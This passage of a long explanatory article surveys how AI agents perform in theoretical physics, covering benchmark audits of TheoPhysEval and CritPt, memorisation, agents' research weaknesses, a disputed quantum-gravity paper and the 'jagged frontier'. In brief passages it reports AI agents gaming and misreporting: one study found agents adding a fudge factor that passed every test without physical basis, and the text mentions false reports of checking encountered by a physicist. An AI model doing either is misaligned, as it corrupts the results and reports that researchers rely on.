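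This kind of checking can miss an error in the key if Astra gave the same wrong answer. A disagreement with Astra led to a second look at the key, but Chandra and colleagues don't describe a similar review of problems on which the two agreed. An expert and an agent working independently would rarely reach the same wrong number, but some contributors used AI to help solve their problems, so not all the answers were independent. Chandra and colleagues also mention that this help could have leaked answers into the models' training data.

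### How much the agents had memorised

Without web access, the number of solved problems across all five agents fell only slightly, from 177 to 174 out of 250. Many of the problems rely on formulas from the literature that the prompts didn't provide, so Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised large parts of that literature.

In their clearest example, the task is to find the vibration frequencies of a field around a particular solution in string theory. The prompt identifies the solution by the paper that introduced it and uses that paper's symbols, so a person could not start without reading that paper. Astra and Opus 5.5 solved the problem without the web, so their training data must have included the paper or later work that uses the same notation.

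In other problems, an agent could have derived what it didn't remember. One is about pumping a quantum property called fermion parity through a chain of particles, and its suggested first step uses a construction from a paper published in May 2026. Astra, Opus 5.5 and Gemini all solved it without the web. That paper may have been in their training data, but they could also have learned the idea from older work or derived it themselves.

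Results on individual problems also varied more than the small overall change suggests. Opus 5.5 scored 46 on both tracks, but it solved two problems only with the web and two others only without it. GLM's results differed between the tracks on 17 problems, 11 of which it solved only without the web. Four of those 11 are linked problems on electronic structure, where GLM made an early sign error with the web and carried it through. For these problems, the prompt supplied key references even without web access. One run per track is too few to separate the effect of the web from chance.

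The evidence of memorisation is good for particular problems and for the two strongest agents, but the two totals alone don't show how much of the literature the models have memorised. A better test would compare problems based on old, much-cited papers with equally hard ones based on papers published after the training cutoff.

### CritPt's low scores

*Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) introduced 71 unpublished research challenges written by more than 50 physicists. One is a public example, and the other 70 are used for scoring. Epoch AI compares them to entry-level research projects and reports that experts spent over 40 hours on average reviewing each one. The answers are numbers, formulas or short Python functions, and a program marks them.

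*Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32 per cent on CritPt and that GPT-6 Astra did no better. Newer models have hardly improved on this, and in late November the highest score on Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* was 35.7 per cent, by Claude Fable 5.2. Over roughly the same period, the pass rate on FrontierPhysics tripled between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. When scores on one test stop rising while models improve on a harder one, the first test itself may be limiting the scores.

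The way models work may be part of the reason, and it was the natural place to look before anyone had published an audit. Hugging Face's *physics-intern*, an agent system built for CritPt, is designed around the idea that models try to do everything in one go, choosing an approach early and struggling to change course, with nobody to catch their mistakes. The public example, a problem in quantum error detection, illustrates this. Schwartz's experience with Claude suggests that the diagnosis is partly right, but it can't explain why models that fail in this way on CritPt do so well on TheoPhysEval, whose problems seem harder on average to Chandra and colleagues.

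### The Yale audit

In September 2026, researchers at Yale and the trading firm Jump Trading published an audit of CritPt and five other physics benchmarks. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, recruited faculty members and graduate researchers to go through questions in their own fields. They sorted the apparent failures into three classes:

- **Model error:** the question and the reference answer are sound, and the model's answer is wrong.
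- **Grader error:** the question, the reference answer and the model's answer are all sound, but the marking program rejects the model's answer.
- **Benchmark error:** the reference answer is wrong, or the question is ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete.

Grader errors can be simple, as in one PHYBench question. Three identical balls of weight P touch each other on a smooth table, with a rope around them and a fourth ball on top. The task is to find the tension T in the rope.

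The top ball presses on each lower ball with a force N along the line between their centres. The vertical parts of the three forces support its weight, so 3N√(2/3) = P and N = P/√6. The horizontal part, N/√3, pushes each lower ball outwards. The rope pulls it back with a force of √3T, so

T = N/3 = P/(3√6).

GPT-5.6 Sol gave this answer, which equals the reference answer, √6P/18 (both are about 0.136P). PHYBench's program compares the structure of the two expressions and gave the model zero. Substituting P = 1 into both, as Chandra and colleagues do with their formulas, would have shown that the answers matched.

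Benchmark errors can be just as obvious. One question from PRISM-Physics asks how long an electron takes to reach a detector, but gives neither its speed nor the distance. Another, from the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), asks for the ratio of 1 − cos θ for two different angles, and its reference answer is −√2. The ratio can't be negative, because 1 − cos θ is never negative. GPT-5.6 Sol had given the correct answer, 2 − √2.

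In the table, HLE-Physics is the text-only physics part of HLE, and CMT-Benchmark covers condensed matter theory. The counts for GPT-5.6 Sol follow from the percentages that Ansari and colleagues report. The model made four attempts at each question, except on CritPt before the audit, where it made five.

| Benchmark | Questions before and after | Correct answers before | Correct answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
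| UGPhysics | 100, 82 | 332 of 400 (83.0%) | 302 of 328 (92.1%) |
| PHYBench | 100, 87 | 106 of 400 (26.5%) | 314 of 348 (90.2%) |
| PRISM-Physics | 100, 74 | 52 of 400 (13.0%) | 280 of 296 (94.6%) |
| HLE-Physics | 202, 116 | 382 of 808 (47.3%) | 365 of 464 (78.7%) |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50, 49 | 122 of 200 (61.0%) | 171 of 196 (87.2%) |
| CritPt | 70, 54 | 113 of 350 (32.3%) | 189 of 216 (87.5%) |

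The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) led with the finding that only 12 of 250 "wrong" answers were genuine physics errors. That figure covers only the first four of the six benchmarks in the table. Across all six, the auditors attributed 19 of 308 errors to the model.

### Does the audit hold up?

For those first four benchmarks, the auditors reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in every attempt of a separate run, and removed the flawed ones. Removing a question that a model has failed can only raise its score. Suppose a model passes 50 out of 100 questions, and reviewers remove 30 of the 50 failures as flawed. Its score rises to 50/70, or 71 per cent. If they had also reviewed the passes and removed 10 flawed questions there, the score would have been 40/60, or 67 per cent. If they had reviewed only the failures but also removed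 five sound questions by mistake, it would have been 50/65, or 77 per cent.

This matters most for HLE-Physics, where GPT-5.6 Sol's number of correct answers fell from 382 to 365 after the audit. Its percentage rose only because the auditors had removed 86 questions. On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, the number of correct answers rose three- to fivefold even though there were fewer questions, so better marking must explain most of the improvement.

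The failure to review passed questions probably didn't distort the HLE result much, though. In the run that selected the questions, the model passed 104 of the 202 at least once. Without the 86 flawed questions, its score is 104 of 116, or 90 per cent. Even if 21 of the 104 passes were on flawed questions, removing them would leave 83 of 95, or 87 per cent. It would take many mistaken removals to change the result much. Ansari and colleagues also point out that the model often had the right answer to a removed question and failed only because the key was wrong.

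A second concern is that the auditors of these four benchmarks could see the model's answer and an AI-written preliminary review while they worked. A fluent solution can persuade a reader that the reference answer is wrong, much as a polished draft misled Schwartz for a while.

The auditors' disagreements give some idea of how much this could matter. Two people reviewed 196 of the 250 cases and classified 56 of them differently. Most of these disputes were about whether the question or the marking program was at fault, and neither answer blames the model. In 22 cases, however, one reviewer blamed the model and the other did not. Only 12 cases in total were finally classed as model errors, so the third reviewer must have cleared the model in at least 10 of those 22.

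Counting every case in which any of the first reviewers blamed the model would give at most 34 out of 250, or 14 per cent. That is nearly three times the published 5 per cent, but the tests would still account for most of the failures. The AI review could still have influenced both reviewers in the same direction. A sample of cases reviewed without the model's answer or the AI's comments would have settled this.

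CMT-Benchmark gives the cleanest comparison. Experts reviewed all 50 questions, whether or not the model had passed them, repaired 29 flawed ones and removed only one. The marking procedure stayed the same, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score still rose by 26 points. The main weakness is that each question had only one expert reviewer, who could use AI to help.

The 86 flawed questions removed from HLE-Physics are 43 per cent of the total. The share was similar in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that expert mathematicians had written and vetted. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, an update in June 2026 dealt with errors in 42 per cent of the problems.

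### Why CritPt showed 32 per cent

CritPt's official solutions and its marks for individual questions aren't public, so the experts who audited it derived their own answers. They reviewed 56 of the 70 challenges and found flaws in 21, of which they repaired 19 and dropped two.

In challenge 44, for example, the task is to calculate the lowest energy of a honeycomb lattice of quantum spins to three decimal places. The question gives the interaction strength as 1 but doesn't define the spins. Some physicists use the Pauli matrices σ, and others use S = σ/2. Each term in the energy multiplies two spins, so the second choice makes the answer a quarter as large. The auditors added the definition.

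Such repairs account for only a small part of the rise. GPT-5.6 Sol already scored 82.6 per cent on the 56 challenges, or 185 of 224 answers, before the auditors changed any questions. The repairs and the two removals added five points.

Leaving out 14 of the 70 challenges doesn't explain the higher score. The official score of 32.3 per cent amounts to about 22.6 challenges. Even if all of these successes were among the remaining 56, the score on that subset would be only about 40 per cent.

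Tools may explain part of the increase in scores. Artificial Analysis runs the original CritPt without an agent harness, while Ansari and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with tools. But tools can't explain all of it, because Gemini 3.1 Pro's score also rose without them, from 17.7 per cent to 54.6 per cent on the corrected set.

That leaves the marking, where the official answers may be wrong or assume conventions that the questions don't mention, or the program may reject correct answers. Some of the auditors' answers may also be wrong. They could use AI here too, so an auditor and the model might have made the same mistake. Publishing the official solutions would settle this but would also spoil the benchmark for future models.

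Two other results support the auditors. TheoPhysEval, which used different problems and different experts, also found that leading agents solve most problems of this kind. Anthropic separately had experts correct 31 CritPt questions, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88.4 per cent on the corrected version. Anthropic has an interest in high scores, and Ansari and colleagues warn that the figures aren't directly comparable, but Anthropic's experts were a second group to find many flaws.

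CritPt's makers don't appear to have published a direct reply to the audit, but they have released a revised dataset, CritPt v2. DoNews' *CritPt* listed the release in late October and describes it as 70 problems written by physicists for offline testing. Artificial Analysis gives models a tool for running code in the new version, which removes one difference between its tests and the Yale ones. It keeps the old results on a separate page, where readers could still take a score of about 35 per cent as the limit of what models can do in physics.

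### What GPT-5.6 Sol still got wrong

After the corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol still answered 45 of the 462 questions across the six benchmarks correctly at most once in four attempts. Nineteen of these were in HLE-Physics. Ansari and colleagues looked for patterns in the failures. In most of their examples, the model has the relevant physics knowledge but doesn't stick to the question.

Sometimes the model answers a related question instead of the one asked. One problem asks for the sum of the symmetry factors of three diagrams. A symmetry factor counts the ways of rearranging a diagram without changing it. In all four attempts, the model correctly found the factors 48, 16 and 128, but it added their reciprocals and got 35/384, or about 0.09, instead of 192. Physicists usually divide by these factors, so the model may have followed the usual procedure instead of the instructions. In a question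 about light from a sodium lamp, it used a wavelength it had been told to exclude.

The AI model also overlooks special cases. One question is about superconductivity in a model of electrons on a lattice, and allows the rate at which electrons hop between sites to be zero. Electrons that can't move can't carry a current, but in all four attempts the AI accepted the claim that the system is superconducting. In a CritPt challenge, it left out the complex phases of some parameters. In one attempt it explicitly assumed they were real, though the question didn't say so.

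In other cases, the model uses a correct result where it doesn't apply. When a projectile explodes in mid-air, its centre of mass continues along the original path until the first fragment lands. The model used this to work out where the fragments land, but they can land at different times.

For example, suppose a shell is 20 metres up and moving horizontally at 10 metres per second when it bursts into equal halves. One half goes upwards at 15 metres per second relative to the shell and the other downwards at the same speed. If gravity is 10 metres per second squared, the lower half lands after one second and the upper half after four, at horizontal distances of 10 and 40 metres. The average distance is 25 metres, but the intact shell would have landed at 20 metres.

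The model made a more specialised version of this mistake in a problem on spectral actions, which are used to derive the equations of physics from geometry. Three of its four attempts took a minus sign from a paper about a similar quantity. The sign was correct in the paper but didn't belong in this calculation.

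## Where agents still fall short in physics research

For every problem in TheoPhysEval, someone had already chosen the theory, asked a question about it, and turned that question into a calculation with a numerical answer. Chandra and colleagues point out that a physicist reaches a concrete calculation only late in the research process. They offer this as one explanation for why agents with near-perfect scores have not made a notable breakthrough on their own.

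For an article published in November 2026, Kagan-Kans interviewed Suvrat Raju, who helped run that benchmark, and half a dozen other theorists about how AI is changing their field. Most of what they and their colleagues say about agents' weaknesses rests on their impressions rather than on measurements.

### Choosing a problem, and knowing when to change it

When Chandra and colleagues asked agents for new research problems, the agents dwelt on details that a person might find dull. Agents were also poor at changing direction. When a problem is too hard, a good researcher looks for a simpler one that is just as interesting, but in the group's experience agents seldom do this. The researchers say they can't quantify either observation and that others may have had different experiences.

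Sous, who led the Yale audit, gives a famous example of such a switch. Near the temperature at which a magnet loses its magnetism, the distance over which its atoms act together grows as |T − T_c|^(−ν). Theorists wanted ν in three dimensions and couldn't calculate it directly, but in four dimensions it is exactly ½. Kenneth Wilson and Michael Fisher therefore worked in 4 − ε dimensions, where for the simplest kind of magnet

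ν = ½ + ε/12 + 7ε²/162 + …

Setting ε = 1 brings the answer back to three dimensions. The first correction gives 0.583 and the second 0.627, while the best modern value is 0.630. An agent that scores 98 per cent on TheoPhysEval could surely work out these terms. The hard part was realising that it would help to study a space with 3.9 dimensions, even though no such space exists.

There is little measured evidence on this point. The physicists who read GPT-6 Astra's FrontierPhysics attempts blamed poor physical intuition for about a third of the failures, but the brief for those attempts had already set the question. One small result from TheoPhysEval is more relevant. Without web access, Astra rejected two problems as impossible, but it solved both when it could search. So it can misjudge whether a problem is worth pursuing, at least when it lacks the relevant paper.

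Taste is hard to test partly because physicists don't agree about it. Schwartz told the American Physical Society's spring meeting that a sense of which problems are interesting would be a key scientific skill, according to APS News (2026). Von Hippel is more sceptical that anyone can simply identify the best work. He wrote that "the best research is not obvious" in *The Timeline for Replacing Theorists Is Not Technological* (4 gravitons, 2026), a response to a forecast by Jared Kaplan of Anthropic that AI would replace top theorists. He expects AI companies to aim at topics their staff have heard are important, which would make progress differ between subfields for social reasons.

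If he's right, "good taste" in an agent would mean sharing the preferences of a particular group of physicists. Researchers could still measure this by having experts rank a mixed list of proposals from agents and colleagues without knowing which was which, then review the ones that had been pursued a few years later. Nobody appears to have done this.

### Keeping a long project consistent

Sous writes that the best models still drift during a research project, make inconsistent choices and forget what they have already established. They often know the mechanics of the work but struggle to find the next meaningful step. His own audit showed that models answer most well-posed physics questions correctly, so he has no obvious reason to play down their abilities.

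Forgetting a convention can cause serious errors. Some physicists define the square of a particle's four-momentum so that p² = m², and others so that p² = −m². A particle travelling between two interactions then contributes a factor proportional to 1/(p² − m²) in the first convention and 1/(p² + m²) in the second. Either convention works, but an agent that derives half of a calculation with one and later derives the rest with the other will get a wrong answer, even if each half is correct on its own.

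The string theorist Emil Martinec describes the same weakness in a comment on Woit's *HEP-TH and AI* (2026), a blog post that asked physicists for their experiences. He writes that Claude handles textbook problems correctly but gets lost on long chains of inference without guidance. He has it read the background material, describe the task in its own words and write a plan, which he revises before working in short stages with clear milestones. He says, half joking, that Claude makes mistakes in symbolic algebra ten times faster than he can, which at least lets him explore more possibilities.

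Nguyen (2026) studied this more systematically in *Can an AI physicist write correct code without understanding the physics?*, supervising Claude-based agents over 57 sessions while they built cosmology software. The agents fixed most bugs on their own, but they treated symptoms instead of causes and redesigned the program only when he supplied the physical idea. They also added a fudge factor that passed every test but had no physical basis. Suppose a program gives 80 when the correct answer is 100. Multiplying by 1.25 makes the test pass, but the program will be wrong again as soon as someone changes the inputs.

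Jacques Distler, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin, ran into something similar in ordinary software. In *Code* (2026), he praises Claude's programming where a thorough set of tests exists, but says that without one, things can go "wildly off the rails". In one place, the program had to copy a piece of text before changing it. Claude used a copying command that also converts the text's encoding, which failed on unusual characters such as 𝔸. Distler had to point out the error and ask for tests that would catch it.

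The nine-loop calculation is good evidence on the other side. It ran for several days with almost no guidance and gave the same coefficients by two methods, which would have been unlikely if the agent kept losing its conventions. Newer models don't explain the difference, because the calculation ran in August, a couple of weeks before Sous published his complaint. But as von Hippel stresses in 4 gravitons, the calculation had a clear recipe. The agent could follow the recipe from step to step, whereas Sous says agents struggle to find the next step.

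The Turkish physicist Emre Onur Kahya reported in October that Claude Opus 5.5 had recreated the core of his doctoral thesis in 10 hours. The same work had taken him a year and 500 pages of calculation by hand. This also shows that an agent can sustain a long calculation, though a thesis that has been public for years is a weaker test than new work.

### The diagrams that Claude couldn't do

In May 2026 Distler was working with Andreas Karch, also at Austin, on a project that needed a batch of Feynman diagrams in a three-dimensional theory. Karch tried to get Claude to calculate them. Distler wrote in a comment under his post that the results were "nothing short of hopeless". He found this remarkable because software packages had done such calculations for decades and any second-year graduate student could do them. He concluded that he would have to do all the calculations himself.

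The theory was of a type called large-N, which contains many copies of the same field. Diagrams in such theories can look odd even to people who know the usual rules. Suppose two particles interact with strength g/N, and the interaction can pass through a chain of loops. In three dimensions each loop of massless particles contributes 1/(8p), where p is the momentum flowing through it, and the N copies multiply this by N. With alternating signs, the chain adds up to

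(g/N) × [1 − g/(8p) + (g/8p)² − …] = (g/N) / (1 + g/(8p)).

When p is small, this becomes 8p/N, which no longer depends on the strength g. It grows with p, whereas a massless particle carrying the force would give 1/p². Every further diagram has to include this unusual factor. Distler doesn't describe his theory in enough detail to tell whether Claude went wrong here.

Five months later Karch was a co-author of TheoPhysEval, whose problems the best agents nearly all solved, including those on quantum field theory. He told Kagan-Kans that he now has agents running almost 24 hours a day. He also admitted to having written one of the subtly wrong answers that Astra caught. Since then he has sent Astra one of his old papers each day, and it has something to say about nearly all of them. (OpenAI gives him an expensive subscription for free.)

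Better models are the most likely explanation for the turnaround. Distler's post that week was about Claude Opus 4.7, which is several versions behind Opus 5.5. When Raju presented early results in September, leading models solved about 60 per cent of his problems. Astra later solved nearly 90 per cent, even before the organisers had corrected the answers. The problem set wasn't finished in September, so the two figures don't come from quite the same test.

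The set-up may also have mattered. Distler doesn't say whether Claude could run the diagram software he had in mind or had to do the integrals itself. The tasks also differ, because a TheoPhysEval problem has one answer that an expert had already found, whereas a research project may need dozens of diagrams with the right relative signs, and nobody knows the total in advance. Distler doesn't give the prompt, the number of attempts or a description of the errors, so we can't distinguish between these explanations from his report. Giving the same diagrams to Opus 5.5 or Astra would take little effort and would resolve most of the uncertainty.

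According to the same post, Claude told Distler that it didn't know the answer to a question about nilpotent orbits, a topic in the mathematics of symmetry, and that guessing would waste his time. That is a small improvement on the false reports of checking that Schwartz encountered.

### Theories that a calculation can't confirm

Physicists have no accepted theory of quantum gravity, which would combine general relativity with quantum mechanics. On 25 November Venkatesa Chandrasekaran of Stanford posted a proposal for one, *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran, 2026). He had developed several of its calculations and proofs with GPT-6 Astra over some months, using about 400 million tokens. People on social media soon claimed that AI had found a theory of everything. These details come from Steed's *数学已被 AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), a Chinese article that also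 retells Kagan-Kans's interviews.

The paper is about causal diamonds, regions of spacetime enclosed by two cones of light rays. Chandrasekaran defines a "clock" that measures how far a light ray travels before it reaches the place where the cones meet. Gravitational waves delay the ray. He argues that if the clock reading has a maximum, the region can have only a finite number of independent quantum states, and he derives the entropy of black holes from this.

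Four days later Mogni (2026), in *Comment on "An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone"*, showed that two steps in this argument were not established. The delay depends on the square of the waves' effect on the ray, summed along its path. In quantum mechanics the uncertainty principle stops certain pairs of quantities A and B from both being zero. If they obey AB − BA = iλ, then on average

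A² + B² ≥ λ.

Mogni finds that λ grows as 1/h for wave packets of width h. Dividing the path into N/2 cells, each with its own pair, gives N/2 contributions that each grow as N, so the minimum total grows as N². As the resolution gets finer, the minimum clock reading eventually exceeds any fixed limit, leaving no states below that limit. Mogni proves this for a simplified, linear version of the theory and leaves open whether it holds for the full version.

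The other gap is closer to circular reasoning. To count the states, Chandrasekaran compares the uncut region with a sum over states on a cut through it. Each state adds an amount between c and 1 to the corresponding total T, where c is a fixed positive number. If there are d states, then

cd ≤ T ≤ d,

so T is finite exactly when d is. The proof that d is finite needs an independent reason to believe that the sum converges, and Mogni argues that the paper doesn't supply one.

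Oppenheim (2026), in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, reached a similar conclusion about this step within a day of the paper's release. He works on a rival theory, so he isn't neutral, but he published his reasoning. He also had a swarm of Claude agents list 21 known obstacles to this kind of approach and check the paper against them. They judged that it solved one, sidestepped seven, used assumptions to get past six and didn't mention the other seven. Oppenheim traces many of the difficulties to the general approach, which stalled in the 1980s, so they can't all be attributed to Astra.

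Physicists can therefore use mathematics to rule out a faulty theory of gravity quickly, but they need observations to confirm one. Farmer (2026), in *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics*, uses general relativity as the comparison. Einstein's theory gave the right value for an unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit, 43 arcseconds per century, but astronomers already knew that number. The stronger test was its prediction that the Sun would bend passing starlight by 1.75 arcseconds, twice the Newtonian estimate, which British astronomers set out to check during the 1919 eclipse. Both theories were mathematically consistent, so physicists needed the observation to choose between them.

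No such observation is in sight for quantum gravity. Quantum corrections to gravity typically have the relative size (E/E_P)², where E is the energy of a collision and E_P is the Planck energy. The Large Hadron Collider reaches about 10⁻¹⁵ of E_P, so the correction is about 10⁻³⁰. A theory that predicts twice that correction would also pass every present test. Reaching E_P with the same magnets would take a ring 10¹⁵ times larger than the collider's 27-kilometre ring, with a radius of more than 400 light years.

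A program could reject a wrong formula for the cosmic-string integral in seconds, and even Yang–Mills theory had a theorem that experts could state and Lean could check. Daniel Harlow of MIT told Kagan-Kans that nobody can provide a machine-checked certificate for the theory of quantum gravity, because it isn't clear what the rules are. Karch thinks physicists are short of experiments, not ideas. Human theorists face this problem too, but agents make it more pressing because they can produce candidate theories much faster than anyone can read them.

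### Why there has been no breakthrough yet

Steed reports that AI has not yet made a major discovery in physics, though none of the physicists would rule one out in the near future. The 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof came closest, but Karch said publicly that it tidied things up for people who are fussy about mathematics and that physicists didn't care.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggests that AI mastered mathematics and programming first because both have self-contained ways of checking an answer, and training depends on such checks. Some physicists he knows put their field six to twelve months behind mathematics. On this view, agents struggle with both taste and quantum gravity because neither comes with a way to check whether an answer is right.

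A simpler possibility is that breakthroughs in fundamental physics are rare, whether people or agents are looking for them. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia and a long-standing critic of string theory, thinks the field largely collapsed after the 1970s, when theorists stopped getting experimental results that showed them how to improve their theories. If a field produces one real breakthrough every five years on average, the chance of seeing none in a given year is 82 per cent, so a year without one is very weak evidence about agents. The contrast with mathematics is harder to explain away. Agents have settled a series of famous mathematical problems in the same months, and Woit calls the contrast dramatic.

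If a lack of checkable answers is holding agents back, they should do well in the parts of physics with plenty of new data, such as materials or astronomy, before they make progress on gravity. If the problem is a lack of taste, more data won't help much.

### A third more papers

The number of papers is easier to measure than their value, but an early count used the wrong dates. In February Woit noticed that the high-energy theory section of arXiv, where physicists post their papers, listed 780 papers for December 2024 and 1,192 for December 2025. Physicist Philip Chang had Claude Code repeat the search, as he describes in *AI analysis on AI impact on hep-th publications* (Chang, 2026). The numbers were right, but they were based on the date of each paper's latest version. Chang ran the search again with original submission dates, and Woit later acknowledged the mistake.

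The mistake makes the number of new papers appear to rise even when it is constant. Suppose 1,000 new papers appear every month and authors revise 200 of them, once each, some months later. A search of an old month finds the 800 that nobody revised plus 200 older papers revised that month, or 1,000. A search of the latest month finds all 1,000 new papers, because nobody has revised them yet, plus the 200 older ones, or 1,200, which looks like an increase of 20 per cent.

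With the correct dates, the rise was real but came later. Woit found that submissions over three months in mid-2026 were about a third higher than in previous years, and in August they were 49 per cent higher than a year earlier. The increase for January to October was about 30 per cent, according to Steed, and no annual rise in the previous twenty years had exceeded 8 per cent.

The timing makes AI the obvious cause, but few of the papers Woit looked at openly relied on AI-generated results, so nobody knows how many of the extra papers depend on AI. In August, Woit saw no sign that the papers were getting better or more interesting, "rather the opposite". Schwartz thinks many are badly written but that the science in them is probably fairly solid. He is not a typical author, though. During his interview he counted 20 sessions running on his computer, each working on a different problem with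 10 to 20 agents.

Aaronson compares the flood to an endless buffet, with more food than anyone can digest, even if it is all excellent. Karch says people with big ideas now have to keep quiet about them, because anyone who hears a good idea can immediately have an agent work on it.

### What students are supposed to calculate

Until recently, a supervisor might have given a new doctoral student one of the TheoPhysEval problems as a first project. The student would learn the literature and the techniques, and might get a small original result. Chandra and colleagues say such projects are no longer appropriate unless everyone understands that they are for training and not for the result. They also worry about cost, because harder problems may need far more computing than these did. Theory has always been cheap compared with experiment, which helped poorer institutions compete.

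Karch believes people come to understand the concepts by doing enough mechanical problems, and he doesn't see how students could skip that stage. Raju has stopped taking doctoral students for now because he wants to see what they would be facing. Some students already write training questions for data companies at $80 to $100 an hour. Karch calls this nice extra income but not a career, and it doesn't include health insurance.

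Some people don't regret the loss. When a reader suggested that Distler give his tedious diagrams to a graduate student, he replied that students learn from the stimulating parts of a project and shouldn't get only the boring ones. In Woit's comments, the physicist Chethan Krishnan writes that AI has made it much easier to enter an unfamiliar subfield, so he less often drops ideas that lead too far from what he knows. Another commenter, signing as Moshe, has found that agents can turn highly mathematical subjects into explicit examples, so an outsider no longer has to learn the whole language first.

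Both men already know how to tell a good explanation from a bad one. An anonymous commenter in the same thread noticed that ChatGPT's explanations seemed knowledgeable on unfamiliar subjects and rather shallow on familiar ones. First-year students know very few subjects well, so they may not notice when an explanation is shallow. Nobody has had time to study whether students can build up judgement by supervising agents instead of calculating.

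### Why some physicists expect the gaps to close

The most specific forecast comes from Schwartz, who told Kagan-Kans that by next summer AI will do most of the creative steps and write papers from start to finish without help, and that a year later people won't understand what it is doing. He summarized his reasoning as "AI will keep getting better and better at physics. We will not" on a slide that Chua photographed at the spring meeting in Denver.

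The recent record partly supports him. In *Can Theoretical Physics Research Benefit from Language Agents?* (June 2025), Lu, Jin and colleagues listed physical intuition, respect for constraints and reliable reasoning as critical gaps. They argued that prompting alone could not fix these and that physics needed agents trained specifically on its patterns of reasoning. Sixteen months later, general-purpose agents in ordinary consumer software solved nearly all of the TheoPhysEval problems from a single prompt each. For concrete calculations, the gap in reliable reasoning had mostly closed without the special training.

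The complaint that agents lack intuition has lasted longer. Martinec wrote this summer that Claude had none, although he added that it had surprised him once or twice. Moshe broadly agreed, but warned in the same thread that the models improve so fast that any verdict on them goes out of date within weeks. Lupsasca made a similar argument from OpenAI's side when he asked listeners to Latent Space to imagine where another six months or a year would lead.

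Progress in taste is hard to extrapolate because there is no score for it. If checkable answers drove AI's progress so far, there is reason to expect taste to improve more slowly. Schwartz regards the lack of checks as a temporary obstacle. Despite his criticism of Chandrasekaran's paper, Oppenheim also thinks AI will probably make progress on quantum gravity eventually, and he wants physicists to agree beforehand on tests that any candidate theory must pass. He suggests three: it should give the right black hole entropy by counting microscopic states, have the symmetry of general relativity, and reduce to general relativity in the classical limit. Passing these tests would not confirm a theory, but an agent could at least work towards them.

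Raju is more cautious about dates. He expects that for at least a few months, AI will continue to do the calculations and people will continue to decide what is worth calculating. He doesn't know what will happen after that.

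## The jagged frontier: what it means and whether physics shows it

The phrase "jagged frontier" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 study in which Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues ran an experiment with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. The experiment used GPT-4 as it was in April 2023, so the results are dated, but people still use the phrase.

Each consultant first did a task without AI, as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work alone, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

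About half of the consultants worked through 18 small tasks for a footwear company, such as proposing ten shoes for a neglected market or drafting a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2 per cent more of the tasks and worked 25.1 per cent faster than those without AI. Graders gave the GPT-4 group's answers about 5.8 out of 10 on average, compared with 4.4 for the group without AI.

The other half had to tell a chief executive which of a company's brands had the most room to grow. The spreadsheet they received looked complete, but the right answer depended on details in a set of interviews. Without AI, 84.5 per cent of consultants got it right, compared with 70.6 per cent with GPT-4 and 60 per cent with GPT-4 and the introduction. The gap between the two GPT-4 groups could be due to chance. Graders who didn't know the right answer found the recommendations written with GPT-4 more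 coherent, even the wrong ones.

The researchers tried both sets of tasks on GPT-4 beforehand and adjusted them until one was within its abilities and the other wasn't. So the experiment shows that GPT-4 could help with one realistic task and hurt performance on another that seems about as hard, and that skilled people don't always notice the difference. It can't show how common such pairs are. Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge that having only one task outside the frontier is a limitation.

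The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy came up with "jagged intelligence" in July 2024 to describe models that solve complex maths problems but fail to tell whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. Ethan Mollick, one of Dell'Acqua's co-authors, replied three minutes later with a link to their paper, and Karpathy wondered whether he had picked up the phrase from it. *Phrase* (O'Toole, 2026), a message to a mailing list on American dialects, reprints the exchange.

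People have used "jagged" to describe three different things. Dell'Acqua and colleagues measured how much AI helps people, while Karpathy meant what a model can do by itself. The hosts of Latent Space meant how fast a model improves in different kinds of work. A pocket calculator is extremely jagged in Karpathy's sense but not in theirs, because it hasn't improved at anything for decades.

### A definition and an invented example

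To make Karpathy's version precise, put a set of tasks in order of difficulty for people, for example by how long a competent person needs. If an AI's success rate falls steadily along that order, its frontier is smooth. If not, it is jagged. In symbols, the success rate on task i is

p_i = f(d_i) + e_i,

where d_i is the task's difficulty for people, f is a steadily falling curve, and e_i is how far the task lies above or below the curve. Jaggedness is the typical size of e_i.

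Here is an invented example:

| Task | Time for a person | AI success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a customer's email | 5 minutes | 98% |
| Find the wrong entry in a scanned table | 10 minutes | 60% |
| Fix a bug in a short program | 30 minutes | 95% |
| Seat 40 wedding guests, some of whom are feuding | 1 hour | 70% |
| Derive a textbook formula | 2 hours | 90% |
| Plan a new research project | 1 week | 40% |

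The success rates go up and down, so this frontier is jagged. But a tester who left out the scanned table and the wedding would get 98, 95, 90 and 40 per cent, and the frontier would look smooth. One who used only the table, the wedding and the formula would get 60, 70 and 90 per cent, and might conclude that the AI does better on harder tasks.

Whether the frontier looks jagged also depends on the pass mark. If the AI has to succeed at least 80 per cent of the time to count as able to do a task, it alternately passes and fails down the list. With a pass mark of 50 per cent, it passes everything except the research project, and the frontier looks smooth again.

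The shape also depends on how the tester measures difficulty. Most people can eventually seat the guests, but few can fix the program, however long they have. If the tester ranks the tasks by how many people can do them at all, the order might be email, table, wedding, program, formula, project. The success rates would be 98, 60, 70, 95, 90 and 40 per cent, with one broad dip instead of a zigzag.

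Chance can also look like jaggedness. Suppose an AI has a 60 per cent chance of success on each of ten equally hard tasks. After one attempt at each, it will typically have solved about six and failed about four, and someone will attribute the failures to something other than chance. Running each task ten times would distinguish chance from jaggedness. With a 60 per cent chance on every task, about nine tasks in ten would have four to eight successes, whereas a jagged AI would have many tasks with nine or ten successes and many with none or one.

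### What researchers have measured

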